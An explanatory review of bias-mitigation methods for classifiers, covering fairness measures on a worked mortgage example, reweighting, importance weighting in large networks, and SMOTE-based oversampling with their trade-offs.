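# Post-hoc fairness interventions and their limits on intersectional and changing discrimination

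## The methods, the fairness measures and the kinds of bias

Post-hoc fairness interventions are corrections that engineers make to a decision model after discrimination has entered the records it learns from, without changing the process that produces those records. A bank that has treated young applicants unfairly could change how its staff judge them. A post-hoc intervention instead works from the old files and adjusts the data, the training or the predictions. The technical literature on these interventions is large. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) collects 33 methods from 25 prominent papers on yes-or-no decisions alone.

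The model is usually a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into categories, here "yes" and "no". In lending, each past application supplies features, such as income and education, and a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. The label may be an event (the borrower repaid) or a judgment (the loan officer said yes). If it is a judgment, the model learns the officer's prejudices too. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged a similar problem at the lender Earnest. It said Earnest had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and never tested them for disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one group from a rule that looks neutral. The groups allegedly at risk were Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants, according to *Disparate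 Impact Lives* (2025), a legal briefing by Gray, Hall and colleagues.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the designers want to prevent unequal treatment. Deleting the attribute from the data does not help much. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute this to "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can infer the attribute. An insurer that never asks about race may still ask for a customer's address and whether they smoke, and Waller and colleagues point out that both can correlate strongly with race.

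### Measuring a gap between two groups

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) use an invented mortgage bank as their example in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. The bank receives more applications than its staff can examine, so a classifier preselects the applicants it predicts will repay on time. The protected attribute is age group, and the test data cover 8,000 past applicants whose outcomes the bank knows.

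| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid on time | 2,000 | 200 |
| Did not repay on time | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Preselected, and repaid on time | 1,400 | 140 |
| Preselected, and did not repay on time | 1,200 | 540 |

The base rate is the share of a group recorded with the outcome that the model predicts. Here it is 33.3% (2,000/6,000) for experienced workers and 10% (200/2,000) for young ones. Gaps of this size are common in real data. In the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*). *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists base rates for seven popular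 datasets. The gaps range from about one percentage point between men and women in a set of chest X-rays to 55 points between ethnic groups in a set of crime figures.

Three measures of fairness recur in this literature. A denotes the group, Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the prediction, where 1 is the favourable value of Y and Ŷ.

Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A), to be the same in both groups. The classifier in the table preselects 2,600 of 6,000 experienced workers (43.3%) and 680 of 2,000 young ones (34%), so it misses parity by 9.3 points. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a cruder test that American employment regulators use. Under this rule, as Narla (2026) describes it in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The young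 workers' rate is 78% of the experienced workers' rate.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), so it covers only people whose actual outcome was good. The classifier preselects 1,400 of the 2,000 reliable experienced workers and 140 of the 200 reliable young ones. Both rates are 70%, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), to be equal across groups. They are both 30% (1,200/4,000 and 540/1,800). The classifier is therefore fair by two of the measures and unfair by the third.

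A group's rate of positive predictions is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate. Groups with equal error rates but different base rates must therefore receive positive predictions at different rates, unless the classifier selects reliable and unreliable people at the same rate and so predicts no better than chance.

With p for the base rate, the positive rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their positive rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). For the mortgage bank, that is 0.233 × 0.4 = 0.093, the 9.3 points found above. Demographic parity therefore strictly conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, but it can coexist with equal opportunity. A second classifier from Bargh and colleagues satisfies both. It preselects the same reliable borrowers but only 400 unreliable experienced workers and 460 unreliable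 young ones. Both groups now have a positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 70%, but the false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 25.6% for young ones.

The choice of measure depends a good deal on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor wherever base rates differ, and that it allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, but "perfect" here means matching the recorded outcomes. Bargh and colleagues warn that measures of this kind need caution where those outcomes are past human decisions, such as hiring. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) objects that equalized odds may do nothing to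 close the gap between the groups, since the bank can satisfy it indefinitely while preselecting young workers less often.

None of the three measures tracks whether anyone is better off. A third classifier for the same bank preselects 600 reliable and 1,200 unreliable experienced workers, and 60 reliable and 540 unreliable young ones. Every rate is 30% in both groups, so all three measures hold exactly. But this classifier preselects 800 fewer reliable experienced workers and 80 fewer reliable young ones than the classifier in the table. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, sometimes along with everyone else. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group and only make two numbers equal. They want designers to set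 a minimum rate that every group must reach instead.

### Where the corrections act

Engineers can intervene at three points. Before training, reweighting assigns weights to the records so that group and outcome become independent, and oversampling adds copied or synthetic records of a rare class or group. During training, adversarial debiasing uses a second model, trained to predict the protected attribute from the main model's output, and trains the main model to make that prediction harder. After training, threshold adjustment applies different score cut-offs to different groups. Counterfactual methods estimate what the model would have predicted if a person's protected attribute had been different. They can be used at any of these points, to guide an edit to the data, a penalty in training or a check on the final predictions.

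People loosely call all of these methods "post-hoc" because they are applied after discrimination has entered the records. Strictly, the term fits only threshold adjustment, which Hardt and colleagues present as a "post-learning step" that does not change the training process.

The choice of stage often depends on access. Changes to the data work with any kind of model, but Waller and colleagues report that critics consider them intrusive because they alter the dataset itself. Changing either the data or the training requires control of the training pipeline. Narla observes that organisations often lack this control, for example because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or an online service returns only predictions. These organisations can then adjust only the outputs.

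### Four sources of a gap

The mortgage table records that 33.3% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repaid on time. At least four different histories could have produced those figures.

The labels may be wrong. Suppose 400 young workers repaid on time and the bank mistakenly recorded half of them as late. Their true base rate is then 20%. Label bias occurs when such errors are more frequent for one group or tend in a different direction. Ceccon and colleagues cite as examples arrest data, which reflect where the police patrol, and medical records that miss disease in people who receive poorer care.

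A group can be scarce in the data, or its members can be present without a recorded outcome. Researchers call the second case the selective labels problem. It arises in lending because only people who got a loan have a repayment record. If the bank used to turn away many reliable young applicants, the data doesn't show that they would have repaid.

The target may also be badly chosen, so that every entry is accurate but measures the wrong thing. The bank presumably cares about getting its money back, but the file records whether payments were on time, so a young borrower who fell behind between two jobs and later repaid in full counts as a failure. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives a similar example from education, where semester grades stand in for a student's potential, but existing discrimination gives one group higher grades than another for the same potential.

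Finally, the difference in base rates may be real. Bargh and colleagues assume this for their bank, reasoning that experienced workers have steadier finances. But a real difference, accurately recorded, can still result from injustice. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a disease that is more common in one racial group because its members have had worse access to healthcare.

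All four histories can produce the same table, which makes it hard to choose a correction. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that no test that uses only groups, predictions and recorded outcomes can always tell apart situations that call for different judgments about fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that faulty measurement and historical injustice leave very similar patterns in the data but call for different corrections. Favier, Calders and colleagues likewise argue in *How to be fair?* (2024) that a method's success depends on the type of bias. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for reducing bias, and every measure of bias, relies on assumptions about causes, including an ethical assumption about which causes a model may use.

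The first classifier in the mortgage table has a true positive rate of 70% in both groups, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity. But if the wrong-label history is the true one, 200 reliable young workers are recorded as unreliable. Suppose the classifier preselects 30% of them, the same rate as for the others recorded as unreliable. It then preselects 140 + 60 = 200 of the 400 reliable young workers, a true positive rate of 50%. This is 20 points below the other group's rate, and the bank could not detect the gap by checking its own records. If the difference in base rates is real, the 70% rate is correct, and the open question is whether the bank should compensate for whatever caused the difference.

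### Combinations of attributes and changes over time

So far there has been one protected attribute and one moment. Discrimination often fits neither simplification.

Intersectional bias is a gap specific to a combination of protected attributes. People who share such a combination, for example Black women, form an intersectional subgroup. A lender might approve women as often as men and Black applicants as often as white applicants, but still reject Black women disproportionately. Measures that consider one attribute at a time would not detect this bias.

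Temporal bias is a gap whose size, direction or cause changes between when the data was collected and when the model is used. It is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) cites Washington State, where reoffending rates changed noticeably after a new law introduced a prediction tool. The tool had been trained on older records, which predicted later behaviour poorly.

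A fairness gap can change even when the model does not. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessed value of a home determines its owner's tax and officials had long over-assessed cheaper homes. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Assessed values stayed fixed between updates, so the over-assessment shrank. Liu's index of it, on which zero means equal treatment, went from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county revised any values. When a new machine-learning system arrived there in 2023, price growth stalled in the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest, and the system over-assessed them. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising and the same system under-assessed them, so the direction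 of the error depended on how the market moved afterwards.

Some fairness measures hold up better than others under this kind of change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the base rates change, and people with a given outcome in a given group look the same as before, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity can fail. For example, the mortgage bank's second classifier preselects 30% of each group. If the base rate among young workers rises from 10% to 20%, it preselects 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25.6% = 34.4% of them, so demographic parity no longer holds.

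A change in the cause of a gap is harder to notice. The bank might stop misrecording young workers' payments in the same year that their incomes fall. The gap in the data could stay the same size, and a correction designed for bad labels would then compensate for errors that no longer occur.

### What developers use

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied how programmers use fairness libraries. They searched public software projects on GitHub for code that calls any of 13 such libraries and, after removing false matches, had 204 projects. About 70% were tutorials or experiments. The remaining 60 addressed real applications, including credit approval and patient care. The sample covers only public Python code, so it would not include a bank's in-house system.

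Of the bias-correction methods used in these 60 projects, 44.8% act during training, 37.9% act on the data and 17.2% act on the finished model's output. Resampling and reweighting made up the largest part of the methods that act on the data. To measure bias, fifty of the projects relied on general quantities such as counts of false positives, and ten used group measures of the kind computed above. None used a measure designed for subgroups, although one of the 13 libraries, GerryFair, was built for that purpose.

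## Reweighting the training records

Reweighting leaves every training record as it is and changes how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out the standard version, which they spelled "reweighing". They also proposed changing some of the recorded outcomes outright, and presented weights as the less intrusive option. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

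w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have both group g and outcome y if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share that do. Combinations that are more common than they would be under independence get weights below 1, and rarer ones get weights above 1.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records. Group A has 200 people, 40 of whom have the positive outcome, and group B has 800, 80 of whom do. The base rate is 20% in group A, 10% in group B and 12% overall.

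| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.6 | 24 |
| A, negative | 160 | 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 | 0.160 | 1.1 | 176 |
| B, positive | 80 | 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 | 0.080 | 1.2 | 96 |
| B, negative | 720 | 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.978 | 704 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 12% (24/200 and 96/800). Group A still counts for 200 records and group B for 800, so the method does not give a small group more influence overall. In this example, it reduces the weight of the small group's positive cases.

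The overall rate also stays at 12%. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they had in mind decisions that use up a limited resource, such as a bank's loans or a university's places. If the total is fixed, one group can gain only what the other loses. A fixed total makes sense for loans but less so for diagnoses, since a hospital that finds more cases in one group doesn't need to find fewer in another.

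During training, the weight multiplies the penalty for an error on that record. Some learning methods cannot use weights, so for these Kamiran and Calders resample the data to the same proportions, drawing 24 of A's 40 positive records and 96 from B's 80, with some repeated. A refinement copies or drops borderline records first, on the assumption that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. On US census data, this refinement cut the gap between the shares of men and women whom a decision tree predicted to have high incomes from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

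The formula gives all 40 of A's positives a weight of 0.6, whether they are borderline or clear cases. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a weight for each record. It estimates how the model's errors on each group would change if a given record were missing, and reduces the weight of records that help one group at the other's expense. In tests of logistic regression on seven datasets with four fairness measures, the more detailed of its two variants more than halved the gap in 19 of the 28 combinations.

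### How the weights shift predictions

Logistic regression shows exactly what the weights do. It predicts the log-odds of the positive outcome, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of contributions from the features. Suppose that group membership is one of those features. Among people in group g with the same other features, weighting multiplies the positives by w(g, 1) and the negatives by w(g, 0), so it multiplies the odds by w(g, 1)/w(g, 0). For A this factor is 0.6/1.1 = 0.545, and for B it is 1.2/0.978 = 1.227. Substituting the weight formula gives the change in log-odds for everyone in the group:

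shift for g = logit(overall base rate) − logit(base rate of g).

For A this is logit(0.12) − logit(0.20) = −1.99 + 1.39 = −0.61 (calculated from unrounded logits). For B it is −1.99 + 2.20 = +0.20. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give this identity in *Reweighting is not Harmless* and note that it holds in large samples when the regression has the right form and no penalty on large coefficients.

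The smaller group, A, moves about three times as far as B because the overall rate is an average weighted by group size. B supplies four fifths of the records, so the overall rate of 12% is much closer to B's 10% than to A's 20%. If the group sizes were reversed, the overall rate would be 18%, and the shifts would be −0.13 for A and +0.68 for B.

Suppose the model predicts "positive" when the probability is above 50%. After reweighting, a member of A gets a positive prediction only if the unweighted model would have given them a probability above 64.7%, while the threshold for a member of B is 44.9%. In this setting, reweighting has the same effect as giving the groups different cut-offs, although the engineers never choose the cut-offs and may not know what they are.

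Kamiran and Calders preferred that the finished model not use the protected attribute, partly because a company may be legally liable for decisions that use it. Without the attribute, the regression has no group term, so the shift has to act through features that correlate with the group, such as postcode. It therefore also affects members of B who share those features. Ionescu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models that leave out the attribute.

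### Who bears the cost

If a positive prediction leads to medical care, a downward shift means some people who need care will not get it. Ionescu and colleagues measured this harm on simulated patients, whose outcomes contained no recording errors. Group B had a base rate of 10% throughout. Group A had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up either a fifth or half of the data, giving six conditions. The researchers ran each condition 3,000 times, with 10,000 fresh records each time. In each run they trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without the weights.

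Reweighting harmed group A most when A was the minority and had the higher base rate. With logistic regression, the share of A's true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Before reweighting, the model missed about 41% of B's true cases. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing was levelling down, meaning that it came from the rise in A's missed cases.

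The method did much better when the minority had the lower base rate. In that case, the minority's rate of missed cases fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by 2.0, so the majority's increase accounted for only 15% of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every condition. The group sizes help to explain this. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 people in A, the 6.1-point rise means about 16 more missed cases in A, while the improvement for B means about 17 fewer in B. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the fairness gain had no downside.

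The result does not depend on logistic regression. Across the six classifiers, the rise for a minority with the higher base rate ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree started with a gap in missed cases of only 0.3 points, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

All of this assumes that the records are right. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the same shift may correct a harm if a group's cases are under-recorded. They give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment. These women's recorded rate can therefore be too low, and the weights would then raise their predicted risk.

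This is a fair reply, but the formula uses only recorded counts, so it cannot account for how many cases are missing. Suppose the recorded base rate is 5% for the 200 people in group A and 10% for the 800 in group B. The weights bring both groups to the overall rate of 9%. If A's true rate is 10%, this corrects most of the error. If it is 20%, the weighted rate is still less than half the true rate. If the recorded 5% was correct, the weights introduce an error.

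The same uncertainty arises in studies of real patients. *Preparing for the bedside* describes five ways to handle race in a health system's model of postpartum depression, three of which use Kamiran and Calders's weights. The recorded rates of depression probably reflected who had received treatment rather than who was ill, so one of the three modifies the weights.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, took their outcome from screening questionnaires for 19,430 patients. Their models flagged minority patients more often than white patients and missed fewer cases among them. According to Ionescu and colleagues, earlier work had found higher risk among white patients, probably because of unequal screening and treatment. The choice of label can therefore reverse the correction, since weights computed from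 diagnoses would tend to raise minority patients' predicted risk and weights computed from questionnaires would tend to lower it.

Reweighting can also turn a small gap between groups into a large one. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reports this for patients who did not speak English. Before weighting by language, the ratio comparing their true positive rate with other patients' was 0.91, where 1 means equality. Afterwards it was 1.35, and the ratio for false positives went from 0.84 to 0.29. In the same study, weights based on neighbourhood deprivation widened the differences between racial groups. Engineers can instead compute weights for combinations of attributes, but each added attribute leaves fewer records per combination. They also have to recompute the weights when base rates change.

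### Networks that fit every training record

A simple model cannot get every training record right, and the records' weights influence which errors it makes. A large neural network may have enough parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to fit every record. It then has no training errors to trade off, and the records' weights can stop mattering.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, were the first to document in detail how the effect of weighting can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photos of each, weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried. Removing photos of one animal from the training set had a lasting effect,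 which weighting failed to undo.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving a record a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Once a linear model separates the two classes perfectly, further training moves its boundary towards the position that leaves the widest margin to the nearest records on either side. Extra copies of a record lie in the same place as the original, so they do not change that position. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* and extended it to non-linear networks.

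Wang and colleagues then showed that reweighting loses its effect in large models because of cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for errors, and not because of model size alone. For a record that the model classifies correctly by a large margin z, this loss is about e^(−z). A weight w turns it into w·e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln w)), so the weight only subtracts a constant, ln w, from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts just 5.5, which matters less as the margins grow during training. If the loss falls more slowly, as 1/z^α, a weight divides the margin by w^(1/α) instead, which still matters however large the margin gets. In their experiments on image data, a weighted loss of this kind improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) reports lower error on the worst-served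 group with another modified loss, in which the margin depends on the group.

This fading can seriously harm fairness. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in a set of celebrity photos with few blond men. They weighted the records so that each combination of gender and hair colour had the same total influence, which goes further than Kamiran and Calders's formula. The smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of test photos in the combination where it did worst. Large networks that fitted every training photo were wrong on more than 60% of test photos in their worst combination, blond men. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the large networks using gender as a shortcut for hair colour and memorising the few exceptions.

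They got a much better result by discarding data. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photos had an error of 15.1% on its worst combination. Deleting records, unlike weighting them, changes which ones the model has to fit. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise reports that deletion still works well after long training, whereas the results of weighting sometimes get worse.

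Deleting records from the larger outcome class to match the smaller one also shrinks any small group inside the larger class. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the risk in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, using models pretrained on general data. In a set of bird photos, deletion removed many of the already scarce land birds pictured over water, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell. On two datasets with more unbalanced classes, weighting records by outcome class improved accuracy for the worst-performing group early on, but those gains collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted the few heavily weighted records. Stopping training early appeared to limit the damage.

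*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help early in training. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, classes with a tenth as many examples take about √10, or 3.2, times as long to tell apart. Suitable weights make the speeds equal but don't change the solution the model eventually reaches.

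Many models in ordinary use never reach the point where the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton had to train a language model for more than 100 passes before its predictions settled, whereas three or four are typical. They also found that L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large parameters, preserves some of the weights' effect. The small neural network in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations had roughly 700 parameters for 7,000 training records, and the weights raised its missed cases by 5.8 points, nearly as much as in logistic regression. For tabular data of this kind, harm to the higher-rate minority is a more pressing concern than the weights losing their effect.

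Between these extremes, weights can still work but may need to be larger than usual. Engineers often keep a large network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that equalises the error rates of a common and a rare class in this setting. With π for the rare class's share of the records and δ for the number of parameters per record, it is

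(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the conventional weight, the ratio of common to rare records. If the rare class makes up 20% of the records and there is one parameter for every five records, the conventional weight is 4 and the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The derivation assumes idealised data and a squared-error loss, but in experiments on photos, fewer records also required a larger weight. Under the same assumptions, no weight makes the two error rates equal once there are two or more parameters for every five records.

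## Oversampling and synthetic records

The simplest form of oversampling copies rare records, which has much the same effect as giving them larger weights. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, instead proposed creating new records between existing ones. Their Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique became the standard method. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it.

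SMOTE picks a record x from the rare class, usually the people with the rarer outcome. It finds the nearest records of the same class, typically five, and chooses one of them at random. It then creates a new record at

x + r(neighbour − x),

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a borrower aged 30 with an income of 20,000, and the neighbour is 40 with an income of 30,000. If r = 0.3, the new borrower is 33 (30 + 0.3 × 10) and earns 23,000 (20,000 + 0.3 × 10,000). The new record gets the same outcome as its two parents. What counts as "nearest" depends on the units. Unless engineers rescale the features first, a difference of 1,000 in income outweighs any possible difference in age.

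Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE with copying on mammography data that had 260 records in the rare class and 10,923 in the common one. With heavy copying, decision trees grew much larger than with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the rare cases.

### Balancing outcomes and balancing groups

Standard SMOTE balances only the outcome, which can widen the gap between groups. In the Adult census data, 24% of people have a high income, and 86% of those are men. If the synthetic high earners have the same mix of men and women as the real ones, making high and low incomes equally common multiplies the odds of a high income by 76/24, or about 3.2, for both sexes. The share with a high income rises from 31% to 59% for men and from 11% to 28% for women, so the gap in the training data grows from 20 to 31 percentage points.

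Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, found a similar widening in a model's predictions. When they applied SMOTE to the Adult data and trained a logistic regression, the overall true positive rate rose from 42% to 70%. But the gap between groups grew from 21 to 33 points in positive prediction rate and from 24 to 37 points in true positive rate.

Fair-SMOTE divides the records by both group and outcome, then adds synthetic records until every part is as large as the largest. Engineers have to list the protected attributes, and gaps on attributes they leave out can persist or grow.

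Equal sizes are only one possible target. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid compared three targets in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*. The table applies their formulas to the 1,000 records from the reweighting example, where group B has the lower base rate.

| | Original | Equal base rates, same total | Extra positives for B only | Equal sizes (Fair-SMOTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
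| A, positive | 40 | 24 | 40 | 720 |
| A, negative | 160 | 176 | 160 | 720 |
| B, positive | 80 | 96 | 180 | 720 |
| B, negative | 720 | 704 | 720 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,880 |
| Base rates, A and B | 20%, 10% | 12%, 12% | 20%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

Keeping the total number of records fixed gives the same counts as reweighting but requires deleting some real records. Adding positives only to B requires just 100 synthetic records. Fair-SMOTE requires 1,880, almost two thirds of the final dataset, including 17 synthetic positives for every real one in A.

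Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues combined each target with three ways of choosing the parent records: at random, near the model's decision boundary, or at random but favoring records near the boundary. They tested the nine combinations on ten datasets with five kinds of classifier and 50 random seeds. No combination did best on every measure.

Their results for race in the Adult data, using logistic regression, illustrate the trade-offs. Without correction, the model selected non-white people at 41% of the rate for white people. Adding positive records for the disadvantaged group, preferably generated from borderline parents, raised this to 88%, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, and accuracy stayed at 82%. Fair-SMOTE's oversampling raised the ratio to 79% and lowered accuracy to 77%, but balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 68% to 76%.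 Two other combinations overcorrected, and the model selected non-white people at more than twice the rate for white people.

Fair-SMOTE's improvement also depends on the measure used. The ratio of selection rates improved, but the difference between them barely changed, from 9 points to 8. Selection rates calculated from the published figures rose from roughly 15% to 38% for white people and from roughly 6% to 30% for non-white people. The ratio improved mainly because the model selected far more people from both groups.

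Popoola and Sheppard (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Performance–Fairness Tradeoff via Protected-Category Sampling*, balanced combinations of attributes. For the Adult data, they merged age, race and sex into eight categories and enlarged the smaller ones to match the largest. Their protected-category SMOTE creates new records by interpolating between members of a category, who may have different outcomes. The method therefore assigns outcomes to the new records at random in a preset ratio, so a synthetic person interpolated between two high earners can be given a low income.

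Popoola and Sheppard tested the method with small decision trees. Their measure of the equalized-odds gap, where zero is fair, fell from 0.88 to 0.15 on German credit data. On the Adult data it fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, it fell from 0.39 to 0.30, but the gap in positive predictions rose from 0.29 to 0.47. They attribute that rise to the outcomes they generated.

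### What interpolation cannot add

Suppose a subgroup has only twelve people in the data. Every synthetic record SMOTE makes from them lies between existing records, and none is a new observation. The range is narrower if SMOTE works within one outcome. If three of the twelve repaid their loans, every synthetic repayer lies on one of the three lines connecting those three people. If they are between 28 and 41 years old, the training data will include no 55-year-old repayer from this subgroup.

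The new records also provide no evidence about how often people in the subgroup repay. Three repayers out of twelve is a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 57%. Three hundred out of 1,200 would narrow the interval to about 23% to 27%, but only if the records described 1,200 different people. If the bank wrongly recorded one of the three as having repaid, about two thirds of the synthetic repayers will be partly based on that error. New information has to come from other people, such as members of the larger groups the twelve also belong to.

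Interpolation doesn't work for categories, because no value lies between "single" and "married". For data with both numbers and categories, Chawla and colleagues proposed SMOTE-NC, which interpolates the numbers and gives each categorical field the most common value among the nearest neighbours. This can leave rare values out of the synthetic records. If sex is one of the fields and a high-earning woman's nearest neighbours are mostly men, the synthetic record generated from hers will be male. Dividing the records by sex first, as Fair-SMOTE does, avoids this for sex but not for other categorical fields.

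### Distorted probabilities

Rebalancing the outcome also distorts the probabilities that a model predicts. Suppose 10% of borrowers default and oversampling raises this to 50% of the training data. The odds of default rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. A borrower with a true risk of 10% then gets a predicted risk of about 50%, and one with a true risk of 20% gets about 69%. In a 2022 study of clinical risk models that used logistic regression, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that rebalancing made the predicted risks too high without making the models better at ranking patients.

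Later studies disagree about how serious the damage is. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated various published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling often made predicted risks less accurate, sometimes much less. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets. SMOTE increased the average difference between predicted and observed rates by only 0.009. Deleting records from the common class was much worse, raising this error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset. Recalibrating the finished model reduced the error by up to 66%.

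When engineers oversample by simply copying records, they can correct the predicted probabilities by dividing the predicted odds by the factor that the copying introduced. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports that this type of correction fails for SMOTE, because interpolation changes where the rare class's records lie as well as how many there are.

Fair-SMOTE also changes the odds by a different factor in each group. In the table above, it multiplies them by 4 in group A and by 9 in group B. If the synthetic records perfectly resembled the real ones, a person with a true probability of 30% would get a prediction of 63% in A and 79% in B. In log-odds, B gains ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 on A, which is exactly the relative shift that reweighting produces. Dividing each group's odds by its own factor would make the probabilities accurate again but also undo the fairness correction.

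### Removing suspect records

SMOTE keeps all the original outcomes, including those that record prejudiced decisions. Fair-SMOTE therefore adds a second step, situation testing, which deletes suspect records. The name comes from discrimination law, where investigators send out pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute. The computer version trains a model, switches the protected attribute in each record and deletes the record if the model's prediction changes. It then retrains the model on the remaining records. In the datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues examined, between 3% and 19% of records failed the test.

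The test checks the model's prediction, not the recorded outcome, so it can delete correct records. It can also miss discrimination that works through correlated features such as address. In a logistic regression without interactions, switching the attribute moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so only people near the cut-off can fail the test.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran measured the effect of this step. They applied it to the original data and to the output of each of six SMOTE variants, again with ten datasets, five kinds of classifier and 50 repetitions. On the original data, it significantly narrowed the gap in positive predictions in 41 of 75 comparisons and widened it in four. Balanced accuracy got worse in 35 comparisons and better in two.

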